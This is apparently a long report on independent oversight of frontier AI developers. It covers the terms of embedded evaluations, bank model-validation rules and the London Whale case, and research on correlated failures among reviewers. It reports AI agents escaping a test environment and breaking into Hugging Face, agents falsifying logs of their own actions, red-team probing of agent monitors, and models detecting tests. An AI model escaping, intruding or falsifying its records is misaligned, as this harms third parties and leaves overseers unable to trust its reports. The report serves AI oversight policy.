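METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Californian non-profit that tests AI models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full chains of thought, and answered a detailed questionnaire about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

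The only embedded part of this work was at Anthropic, where one METR employee spent three weeks on site trying to defeat parts of the system that monitors the company's agents. A member of Anthropic's staff had started that project separately, and METR included the findings in its report.

The four companies had no right to approve the report, which METR describes as an improvement on earlier arrangements. They could still remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the project silently at any time before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

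METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were not easy to defend or very relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each choice is defensible, but both favour the companies.

METR had less control over its next assessment of an OpenAI model. In June, METR (2026) noted at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required that it review and approve the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

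### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the models' behaviour. OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on site, then agreed to two more visits, making six days in total. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators used their access to ask how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing and to request a fuller set of transcripts.

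The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, including roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. They admitted in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. However good their access, the investigators probably missed any pattern that the agents overlooked.

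The records were also unreliable. The investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had falsified the record of their own actions. Embedding evaluators makes it harder for a developer to choose what outsiders see, but it does not stop the system under investigation from altering the evidence. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's evidence scale, logs under the provider's control score 1 even if the assessor reads them in the provider's offices.

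The investigators could not question the model involved or examine OpenAI's infrastructure data directly. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the project's scope and terms, although the published report discussed how much the redactions mattered.

### A pilot with a private report

METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine the company's system for monitoring its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

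Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI found previously unknown weaknesses in how both companies monitor their agents, and Anthropic fixed one within 24 hours. These findings are the best evidence so far that embedded evaluators catch faults that other reviewers miss. METR thought one of its findings at Anthropic would have been very hard to make without knowing the company's infrastructure. But nobody gave remote evaluators the same task, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

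OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot. The public got a broad summary in October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose whether it had, so readers can't tell if the summary is complete. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

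### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators with "ongoing access". They would have desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

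OpenAI's first agreements, which it announced on 16 November, offer less than that. By OpenAI's own description, the assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each of the four organisations will do:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers and that monitors could detect any reasoning behind such behaviour.
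- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access, resources and safety arrangements. The two have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which are tests of whether models behave as intended (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes this part).
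- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some findings.

Mowshowitz thinks the Goodfire arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, since the arrangement's stated aim is to help OpenAI improve its models. The other three arrangements are closer to oversight.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports, with a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

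The rules on interviews are tighter. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way, although it can disclose a refusal to confirm. An employee who knows of a problem that management would rather hide is therefore unlikely to use this route. (A later section discusses whistleblowers.)

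The other agreements have limits too. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can see only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand, and that OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told public radio that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show assessors what concerns staff discuss among themselves.

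### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access comparable to an employee's and says that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The promise is broader than OpenAI's agreements but less definite, since Anthropic says that many details are still open.

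Accenture also does other business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff to use Claude. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what independence requires. They wanted embedded evaluators to have no significant other business with frontier companies, no ownership or governance by those companies, and no payment that depends on the findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture appears to fail the first condition, although nothing suggests that this has changed a finding.

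Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. The partnership with Accenture is not exclusive, and Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once (ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*).

### The terms compared

In the table, a dash marks a term that the accounts named above do not give.

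| Assessment | Who sets the questions | Who picks the interviewees | Who can redact | Can assessors disclose redactions? | Length of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies | METR | — | Each company, for non-public information about itself | Yes, but METR noted only those it judged highly relevant | About a month |
| Hugging Face investigation | Agreed scope: the agents' behaviour | — | OpenAI, for nearly all non-public information | Yes | Six days on site |
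| METR and Redwood pilot | Agreed scope: the monitoring system | OpenAI made some technical staff available | OpenAI, for sensitive information | Not independently | Three weeks |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four agreed claims | OpenAI, though Apollo can ask for others | OpenAI can request it for confidential information | Yes, with their effect on the conclusions | Four months |
| Amodei's proposal for Anthropic | — | Access to staff like that of internal risk assessors | Anthropic, for listed kinds of sensitive information | — | Ongoing |
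| Recommended by Charnock and colleagues | Assessors, in at least three areas | Assessors, with the access of comparable staff | The developer, within narrow limits | Yes, if they affect the conclusions | Continuous |

The terms for outside evaluators have not improved steadily. METR was allowed to mention redactions in its report on four companies. METR and Redwood were not allowed to do so in the later pilot, but Apollo now is.

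### Why control over publication matters

Better access improves what an embedded assessor knows, but regulators, government testers and outside researchers learn only what the assessor is free to publish. Suppose an assessor finds 80% of a company's faults and the company removes a quarter of those findings from the public report. The assessor misses 20% of the faults, but every body that relies only on the report misses the same 40%. A second assessor under the same terms might not help much, because the company would probably remove the same material from both reports. The company therefore remains a common cause of failure for the outside bodies, even if the assessors are excellent.

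A company's control over interviews can also cause assessors to fail together. If OpenAI approved the same few engineers to speak to Apollo and Transluce, both would hear the same account of how the safeguards work and could miss the same fault.

Private findings are still useful, because a company that learns of a fault can fix it. But an assessor who can't publish freely is much like a consultant, and outsiders have to trust the company to act on the advice.

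Embedding evaluators could also create a new common cause of failure. METR took part in all three of the early exercises, has an agreement with OpenAI and was in talks with Anthropic. If METR's methods miss some kind of fault, its assessments of several companies will all miss it. Few organisations can do this work, so the risk is hard to avoid for now.

### The case for starting small

OpenAI has told its critics that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. It told public radio that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and help establish good practice, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for safety claims.

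OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. These concerns are real, since details of how a company contains its agents would help an attacker, and evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. Courts can also force disclosure. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, a bank that had to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

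But such concerns justify removing particular details more than hiding the fact that something is missing. They also only partly justify a list of approved interviewees, since OpenAI can already ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports. No standard existed in November, but detailed proposals did. GovAI had published its paper in September, and in October METR wrote that evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

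The assessors have their own reasons for accepting limited terms at first. METR says its report on four companies had no template to follow, and that it let them withdraw silently partly because it needed good working relationships. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, METR and Redwood did not intend their pilot to give the public a full picture of OpenAI's monitoring, and they expect future evaluations to be more transparent. A short trial also lets both sides solve practical problems before they commit to a permanent arrangement.

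This is a good argument for running pilots, as long as readers don't mistake the pilots for independent oversight. The argument will weaken if the restrictions remain after the practical problems are solved. Mowshowitz takes roughly this view of the November agreements. He welcomes them, thinks they fall short of Altman's promise, and hopes they will lead to something closer to it.

### Minimum terms for independent evidence

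Embedded evidence can count as independent only if the developer cannot select or alter it without outsiders finding out. That requires at least the following terms:

- Within an agreed scope, the assessors choose their own questions, records and interviewees, and they can publish any refusal.
- The company or the assessors announce the assessment when it begins, so that nobody can withdraw from it unnoticed.
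- The assessors control the final text. The company can remove only listed kinds of sensitive information, and the report marks every removal.
- The assessors have no other significant business with the company, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
- They can return to check whether the company has fixed the faults they reported.

Most of these terms come from the researchers' letter or from Charnock and colleagues. Marking every removal goes further than their proposal, which asks assessors to say only whether redactions affect the conclusions. Under that proposal, readers must rely on the assessor's judgement, and METR's experience suggests that an assessor who needs the company's goodwill may object only in serious cases. Giving a regulator the right to read the unredacted report would be a stronger safeguard than marking removals, which does not show what the company removed.

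None of the arrangements so far clearly meets all five terms. Apollo's arrangement comes close to meeting the term on redactions but fails the one on interviewees. The arrangement for METR's report on four companies fails because of the silent exit. The summer pilot fails because the assessors could not independently disclose redactions. Accenture has been promised broad access, but its other business with Anthropic would rule it out under the fourth term.

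## Independent model validation in banks as a template

An embedded assessor comes from outside and needs the company's permission to look at anything. Banks have long used their own employees instead. One group builds a model, and a second group, with access to the same data and documents, tries to find its flaws.

The models banks use are usually statistical formulas, far simpler than language models. Banks use them to decide who gets a loan, to value securities and to work out how much capital they need to absorb losses. If a model underestimates defaults, the bank can lend too cheaply for years before the losses appear. The people who built the model will have trouble noticing the error, since they chose its assumptions and presumably believe them.

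### What American supervisors asked for in 2011

Two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), commonly called SR 11-7, to set out how banks should check their models. The guidance covers the damage a model can do when it contains an error or when someone uses a sound model for a purpose it doesn't suit.

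Under this guidance, a bank should keep an inventory of every model that it uses, is developing or has recently retired. Each entry gives the model's purpose, inputs, validation dates and any limits on its use, and a variant that needs its own validation gets its own entry. Validation has three parts:

- Conceptual soundness: validators examine the theory, assumptions and data behind the model, compare it with alternatives, and feed it extreme inputs to see where it breaks down.
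- Ongoing monitoring: once the model is in use, they check that its data and code are still correct and compare its results with those of other models. They also look at how often staff override it, since frequent overrides suggest a fault.
- Outcomes analysis: they compare the model's forecasts with what happened. One form of this is back-testing, which uses a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

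The agencies called the underlying principle "effective challenge", meaning "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have better incentives if their pay doesn't depend on approving the model, and they need influence because managers can otherwise ignore a correct objection. In slides on the guidance, the St. Louis Fed warns that independence on the organisation chart is not enough.

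According to the 2011 guidance, one sign of validators' influence is a record of models that the bank changed because of validation. Banks and their supervisors rarely publish such records, so outsiders hear mostly about the failures and can't easily tell how often validation works.

The guidance also says that banks should assess their models together as well as individually, because several may rely on the same assumptions, data or methods and fail at the same time. But it may have made models at different banks more likely to fail together. Validators should check that a model's design is consistent with published research and sound industry practice, which catches unusual models but also gives every bank a reason to choose the method that the others use.

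### One model from developer to supervisor

Suppose a bank wants a model that estimates how likely small businesses are to default on their loans. The developers build it from the bank's records for 2012 to 2019, test it and document how it works. The lending department will own the model, so it is accountable for the model's use and performance.

The validators receive the documents, data and code. They question something that the developers took for granted, which is that a period without a recession is a good guide to the future. They run the model on borrowers from 2009 and find that it predicts a default rate of 2%, when 5% of those borrowers defaulted. (The figures are invented.)

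Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with a fault this serious, or should use it only under very tight limits, until the developers fix it. If they can't, the bank should reject the model. The validators can take their findings to senior managers, and the bank's risk-control staff have the authority to restrict its use.

Internal auditors check whether the validators had the skill and standing to object, whether the lending department has obeyed any limits, and whether anyone is using a model that is missing from the inventory. They do not repeat the validation. Because they look across the whole bank, they might notice that one department gets a temporary exemption for every model it submits. They report to the board, but the guidance gives them no power to block a model.

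The supervisor's examiners visit several banks, so they can notice when more than one relies on the same vendor's faulty data. They do not normally approve a lending model before a bank uses it, although some models that determine capital requirements do need approval. They can criticise a bank's practices and order changes if the practices are unsafe.

The later reviewers still depend heavily on the bank's own records. The validators are also usually employees of the bank, so the design separates roles but not payers. Validators who share the developers' reporting line would get only 1 out of 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's control axis. A validation unit that reports to the chief risk officer is somewhat more separate, but its members' pay and promotion still come from the company that wants to use the model. (The section on who selects and pays evaluators returns to this problem.)

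### The 2026 revision

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, the three parts of validation and the warning about shared assumptions and data, but weakens most of the specific expectations.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
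|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one for the whole firm | Described as common industry practice |
| First validation | Before use, with extra controls where a lack of data prevents it | Generally before use, but an urgent business need may justify using the model first |
| Later reviews | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
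| Serious faults | No use, or very tight limits, until fixed; rejection if the bank can't fix them | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment may be warranted |
| Banks that don't comply | Supervisors expected banks to conform | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The OCC's companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's handbook booklet on the subject.

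The agencies justify the change by arguing that practices which suit one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks. A fixed list of duties can also lead people to fill in paperwork instead of thinking. But the change weakens validators, who could once tell an impatient manager that supervisors expected the bank to hold back a faulty model. The exception for urgent business needs is also worrying, because a manager who wants quick approval can nearly always describe the need as urgent.

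The revised guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should rely on their general risk management for these. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the agencies for leaving bankers to work out much of this alone. By June, however, examiners were asking banks about kill switches and human oversight, and drawing on existing frameworks that included model risk management, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

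The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. It sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers, based on factors including the consequences of a failure, how easily the bank could reverse them, and how much the system does on its own. In an example in the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Riskier uses may need more frequent audits or independent challenge, and human reviewers may need the information, time and authority to stop an action.

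The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It also covers banks that use AI, while most frontier AI risk begins with the companies that build AI.

### The London Whale

In 2012, traders in the London branch of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. One of the traders, Bruno Iksil, became known as the London Whale. The bank lost more than $6.2 billion, according to a news report reproduced in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013).

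The office measured its risk partly by value at risk (VaR), which at JPMorgan was the daily loss that the office was expected to exceed on only 5 trading days in 100. The case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* records that the office exceeded its VaR limit four days in a row in January 2012 and switched to a new VaR model on 30 January. According to Senate investigators, the reported VaR fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million.

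JPMorgan's own task force explained in January 2013 how the new model was approved, and a Senate subcommittee did the same that March. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-96, Volume 1* (2013) lists the head of the task force and the bank's acting chief risk officer among the witnesses.

The task force found that the model's developer had never built a VaR model before, and that he had asked for more support than he got. He reported to a trader, who told him to keep pressuring the reviewers. A temporary increase in the VaR limit was due to expire at the end of January, so the office wanted the model quickly. The task force found some evidence that the bank's Model Review Group hurried as a result, and thought the group may have been more willing to overlook flaws.

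The reviewers did spot one serious weakness. Staff calculated VaR by copying and pasting figures between spreadsheets, a process the reviewers called "error prone", according to the finance magazine CFO. The reviewers approved the model anyway after the office promised to automate the process, which it never did. They also accepted limited back-testing because the office said it lacked the past position data needed for a longer test.

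The bank later found that one spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the rates looked about half as volatile as they were. When the bank returned to the old model in May, its figure for the office's average first-quarter VaR rose from $67 million to $129 million.

A fuller back-test would probably have exposed the problem. If daily results follow a normal distribution and a model reports half the true VaR, losses will exceed the reported figure on about 21 days in 100 instead of 5. Over 40 trading days, a validator should see about eight such losses instead of two.

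The reviewers approved the model nine months after the 2011 guidance took effect. They were competent enough to find the weakness in the spreadsheets but lacked the influence to make the office fix it. Because they approved the model first, the office had little reason to finish the repair.

The halved VaR also misled the bank's central risk managers and investors, who relied on the same figure as the trading office. A single spreadsheet error was therefore a common cause of several failures to spot the risk. The bank had told the OCC about the limit breaches and the new model's effect, but Senate investigators found that the OCC did not follow up. The OCC later called the model's implementation "shocking", according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate's findings.

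A risk measure that used a different method did show a possible loss of $6.3 billion, but a risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The figure was close to the final loss partly by luck, since the measure estimated an extreme loss over a year and was not a forecast. The office also disregarded several other limits, so it might have ignored a correct VaR too. Some of its risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders, according to CFO. JPMorgan Chase acknowledged in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that scrutiny of the portfolio had not kept up with its growing complexity. Another independent measure would have achieved little unless someone outside the office had to act on it.

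### When the supervisor runs its own models

The Federal Reserve checks the largest banks' validation and also uses its own models to estimate how each bank would fare in a hypothetical severe recession. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The banks supply detailed data on their loans and securities, and the Fed's models project each bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters.

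The result helps to set how much capital a bank must hold. Under the rules that have applied since 2020, and with every term expressed as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets,

stress capital buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

The buffer must be at least 2.5%. If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 9.5% in the test and it plans dividends of 0.6%, it must hold a buffer of 3.1% on top of the ordinary minimum.

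When the Federal Reserve runs its own models, the bank neither employs the modellers nor chooses their method. This removes two shared causes of failure that internal validation leaves in place. The data still come from the banks, however, and the Federal Reserve applies the same models to all of them, so an error in its model of commercial property loans, for example, would affect every bank's result. Separate Federal Reserve staff validate the models, and in 2015 its inspector general recommended improvements to that work.

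For years the Federal Reserve described its stress-test models in public but withheld the details needed to reproduce the results. In 2019 it gave two main reasons for withholding them. Banks that knew the models could buy assets whose risks the models underestimated, which would make the banks' holdings more alike. Banks might also copy the models instead of developing their own, creating what the Federal Reserve called a "model monoculture". The first danger is worse than ordinary correlation between reviewers, because banks would have a reason to take more of the risks that the supervisor was likely to miss.

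The case of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies, lends some support to this worry. Their regulator published its stress test in full in 2001. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) found that the regulator left the model's statistical estimates unchanged as the mortgage market changed. The companies kept passing until shortly before the government took control of them in September 2008. The case shows how a published model can become outdated, particularly when changing it requires a formal rule. It doesn't show that publication alone caused the failure, because the test's assumptions about house prices were also too mild.

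Banks reply that a secret model should not set a binding requirement. They can't easily contest the results, which can move sharply from one year to the next, and outside experts can't check the model for errors. Several banking and business groups sued the Federal Reserve over this in December 2024. Secrecy may also protect the tests less than its defenders hope. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) found in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* that one year's projected losses were a good guide to the next year's.

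The banks have since got much of what they argued for. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models in full and inviting comments on its scenarios and on major model changes. Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal, partly because he expected banks to adjust their balance sheets to suit the published models. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve adopted that year's scenarios after public comment. It also kept banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first revise the models in response to comments.

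Publishing the models seems defensible if something else about the test stays hard to predict. The supervisor could vary the scenarios sharply and without notice, or keep a second, unpublished model to look for banks that have tailored their holdings to the published one. Consulting on the scenarios each year makes sudden, sharp changes harder. AI testers have a slightly easier choice, because they can publish their methods and results while keeping the questions secret. They can also release old questions once they have replaced them.

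### What carries over to frontier AI

The model inventory that banks keep would be useful for AI almost unchanged. A developer could list every version of a model, including those only its own staff use, with the tests each has had and any limits on its use. Outside overseers could then check whether they had all tested the same version, which was a problem with Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

AI oversight can also borrow the practice of putting challenges in writing. Validators would record their objections, developers would reply, and whoever made the final decision would give reasons. At JPMorgan, the reviewers' written warning about the spreadsheets later helped investigators see that the bank had known of the weakness. The warning would have done more good if the approval had lapsed automatically when the office failed to automate the process. The 2011 guidance recommends timelines for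 temporary exceptions to validation, and an AI developer could apply them to every conditional approval.

The power to restrict a model should belong to someone whose bonus and targets do not depend on the launch. As in banks, checks should be stricter when the risk is higher. For AI agents, assessing that risk means looking at what an agent has permission to do, as the OCC's framework does. A developer that gives an existing agent access to its training systems should validate the agent again, even if the underlying model is the same.

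Outcomes analysis is much harder to transfer to AI. A VaR model makes about 250 forecasts a year, and the bank learns the next day whether each was right. Catastrophic AI failures provide few or no outcomes to check. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 per deployment, a validator would need about 3,000 comparable deployments without one, and no responsible developer would run that experiment.

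Under the 2011 guidance, a bank with too little data to test a model properly should document the gap, tell senior managers and make up for it with other controls, such as limits on use. This lack of data, an exception in banking, would be normal for the worst risks from frontier AI. The guidance also recommends early-warning measures for forecasts that take years to check. AI developers could count smaller failures, such as agents exceeding their permissions or monitors missing planted misbehaviour. These happen often enough to measure, although nobody yet knows how well they predict a catastrophe.

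AI systems are also less stable than a lending formula, which stays the same until somebody edits it. Recent AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which a formula can't do. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes the OCC's concern that validating a system once may not be enough when updates, new prompts or a vendor's changes can alter its behaviour. After release, validators would need to keep testing the version that customers and staff are using.

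Banks and AI developers also have different incentives. The 2011 guidance treats model risk as a risk that the bank as a whole ultimately bears, and JPMorgan's shareholders paid for the London Whale's losses. An AI catastrophe could fall mostly on people with no stake in the developer, which gives the company less reason to pay for validators who might delay a launch. Bank failures also harm outsiders, so governments send in examiners with legal powers. A validation team at an American AI developer would need that support at least as much, but no federal supervisor routinely examines these companies as bank examiners do banks.

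## Requiring overseers to use different methods

A bank's validators can be independent of its developers and still check each model the way every other bank does. AI overseers can have the same problem if they all run the same hacking exercises and use the same AI model to score the results.

Methodological diversity means that overseers differ in how they look for faults. Adding overseers does not guarantee it, since ten bodies can share one method. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, compare it to checking a long calculation. A colleague who does the sum differently gives more reassurance than the first person repeating the same steps. An AI overseer's method has at least five parts that can differ:

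| Part of the method | What overseers might share | A deliberate difference |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model: who or what could cause harm, and how | All test whether criminals could use the model for hacking | One tests whether the model would sabotage its own developer |
| Test set | All use the same public benchmark | Each writes its own questions and keeps them secret |
| Ways of drawing out capability | All stop the model after the same number of tokens | One allows far more tokens, or retrains the model to remove its refusals |
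| Analysis tools | All use the same AI model as a judge | One relies on people or fixed rules |
| Kind of evidence | All study the model's answers | One studies its internal workings or the company's incident records |

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

A regulator might hope that separate organisations will develop different methods unprompted. Some software engineers had a similar hope in the late 1970s for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

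Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests.

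Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One Irvine program failed on only 97 of the million inputs, and a Virginia program that failed on only 0.23% of inputs overall also failed on 94 of those 97.

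Copying is unlikely to explain the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined, since each involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem were hardest.

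Having several versions still helped. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in a million, and a group of three programs voting together failed about 40 times. If the failures had been independent, the group would have failed about once in a million.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They called it a casual classroom exercise on a small problem, with too little testing and no required development method. They also claimed that their own, stricter experiments had produced different results.

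Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that their programs were more reliable than any for which the UCLA group had published failure rates. They also found no evidence that the group had tested for independence. A team led by NASA's David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, had tested 20 other programs and found that those didn't fail independently either.

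Some of the criticism still stands. The programs were a few hundred lines long, most of the students had under a year's experience outside their degrees, and everyone worked on the same problem. Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not extend to other programs. Reviewing an AI system also differs from writing software, so the experiment doesn't show how often two AI overseers would miss the same fault.

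In the UCLA group's main experiment, six teams wrote the same program, each in a different programming language. But their 64-page specification dictated many of the algorithms, and Knight and Leveson judged the resulting designs to be "for all practical purposes, identical". A regulator could repeat that mistake by making overseers buy their software from different vendors while prescribing each step of the evaluation.

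### Why separate reviewers miss the same cases

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already offered an explanation for failures of this kind. The model's difficulty function gives each case its own probability that someone working alone will get it wrong. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and there are equal numbers of both, so each reviewer misses 30% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both reviewers will miss 1% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% of all cases. If their misses were independent across all cases, both would miss only 9%.

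The two reviewers in this example share no software, training or employer, and within each group of cases their misses are independent. But once the first reviewer has missed a case, it is probably a hard one, so the second reviewer's chance of missing it rises from 30% to 43%. In general, for two reviewers with the same difficulty function,

P(both miss) = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across cases

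In the example, the variance is 0.04, the difference between 9% and 13%. It would be zero only if every case were equally hard, and keeping reviewers apart does not reduce it.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to people who use different methods and may therefore find different cases hard. The variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If the second reviewer's method misses 50% of the cases that the first finds easy and 10% of those the first finds hard, each reviewer still misses 30% overall, but both miss only 5% of either kind, compared with 9% if their misses were independent. Engineers use the term "forced diversity" for requiring different methods instead of leaving the difference to chance. In theory, it can make shared failures rarer than they would be if the reviewers failed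 independently.

Littlewood and colleagues tried the idea on reviewers, using data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Some students learned to check programs by reading the code, and others learned to test programs by running them. The experimenters planted eight faults in each of two simulated programs, all taken from faults they had seen during fieldwork at signalling contractors. The final data covered 27 checkers and 36 testers. The checkers missed one fault 15% of the time, while the testers missed it 94% of the time. The checkers missed another fault 81% of the time, and the testers missed it 28% of the time.

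| Share of planted faults that both reviewers would miss | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One checker and one tester, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

A mixed pair did better than two reviewers of the same kind on both programs, but it did better than independent failures would predict on only one. The evidence is limited because the reviewers were students, there were only sixteen faults, and Littlewood and colleagues calculated the pairs' results from individual miss rates instead of observing real pairs.

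They also proved that if using one method twice works as well as using another method twice, using each once always works better. But when one method is much worse than the other, combining them can let more faults through than using the better method twice. Suppose a new method misses half of all faults, easy and hard alike. Pairing it with the first reviewer's method from the earlier example would let 15% of faults through, while two reviewers using the first method would let 13% through. The new method would need a miss rate below about 43% for the mixed pair to do better.

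### AI judges make similar mistakes

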